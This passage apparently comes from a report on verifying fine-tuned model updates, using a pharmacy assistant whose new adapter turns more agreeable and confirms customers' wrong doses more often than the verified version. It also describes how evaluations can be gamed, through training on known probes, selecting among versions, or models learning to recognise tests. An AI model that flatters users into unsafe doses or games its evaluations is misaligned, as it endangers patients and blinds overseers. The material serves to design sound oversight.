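For the behavioural probes, both versions answered 150 questions on each of three dispositions, with reasoning on and off. A null test comparing the verified version with itself showed no difference beyond the expected noise. If it had, the test would have needed repair before any other result could be trusted. The table shows the results with reasoning off, where the changes were larger.

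| Disposition | Change in acceptable answers (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | −0.8 | −3.1 to +1.5 |
| Referring difficult cases to a pharmacist | +1.1 | −1.6 to +3.8 |
| Correcting a mistaken customer | −4.2 | −7.6 to −0.8 |

The first two intervals lie within the 5-point limit. The third does not, so the model may have become too agreeable, and the evaluators go on to the next tier.

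**Internal diffing.** They compare the two versions with Diff Mining and weight directions. They run both methods on a control adapter trained on harmless text to see what an ordinary update looks like. The control adapter and the new adapter both make some common words more likely, but only the new adapter makes words of agreement such as "absolutely" more likely.

This finding is only a lead, so the evaluators write 200 new questions in which customers state a wrong dose. The verified version agrees with the wrong dose in 6 of them and the current version in 18, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They block the update without running full verification. If diffing had found nothing, they would still have run full verification, because diffing methods miss too much to clear an update.

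**Full verification.** The company adds training examples in which the assistant corrects customers, then trains a new adapter. The evaluators start again from the identity check, but this time full verification is compulsory because the company has trained the model to fix a failure the probes revealed. They repeat the tests behind the original verdict in the configuration that customers will use, and add tests of whether the model agrees with customers' mistakes. People label a sample of each version's answers to check the AI judge. If the model passes, the evaluators store its hashes, weights and answers as the new baseline. If it fails, the pharmacy keeps using the old version.

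### When developers train against the trigger

The pharmacy's second adapter shows how a legitimate repair can weaken a test. Training on examples of corrected mistakes may make the model more honest in general, or it may only teach the model to answer questions like those in the probe set. We can't tell which happened from a good score on the same questions.

Selecting among versions can have a similar effect without any training on the probes. Suppose a version passes if its measured loss is below 5 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 1.8 points. A version whose true loss is 8 points has about a 5% chance of passing. If a developer trains 20 such versions and tests them all, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%, provided the errors are independent. Testing the chosen version on *fresh probes*, new questions about the same dispositions, brings its chance of passing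 back down to about 5%.

Fresh probes have to be run on both versions, because the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. This is another reason to keep the verified weights. Keeping the questions secret until the developer has chosen which version to release also helps, because training can target known prompts, as the attack on AttnDiff showed.

When evaluators test a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record every question, so each secret question should be used only once. A bank of 3,000 would last for ten checks of 300 questions each. Keeping questions secret does not help if the model has learned to recognise tests in general. Evaluators then need questions that look like real use, including long conversations and tasks with tools.

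Random full verification is harder to game. Evaluators could fully verify a random one in ten of the updates that pass the probes, choosing them only after the developer has committed to release. If 30 such audits found no failure, the rate of detectable failures among updates that pass the probes would be below about 10%, with 95% confidence. The audits would also show how often the probes miss a change, which is one of the most important inputs to the expected-cost rule.

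Outside evaluators are better placed than developers to keep probes secret and choose updates at random. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (earning a high score in an unintended way). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire as assessors. Reviewing the tests themselves can reveal a missing subject, such as sycophancy in 2025, which adding new questions on the existing subjects would not.

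Developers can also avoid a trigger by interpreting it narrowly. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its substantive judgements were right. Developers could reduce this discretion by publishing, before training starts, which dispositions they will test, how much drift they will accept, and how many updates they will allow between full verifications. They could publish all of this without revealing any of the test questions.
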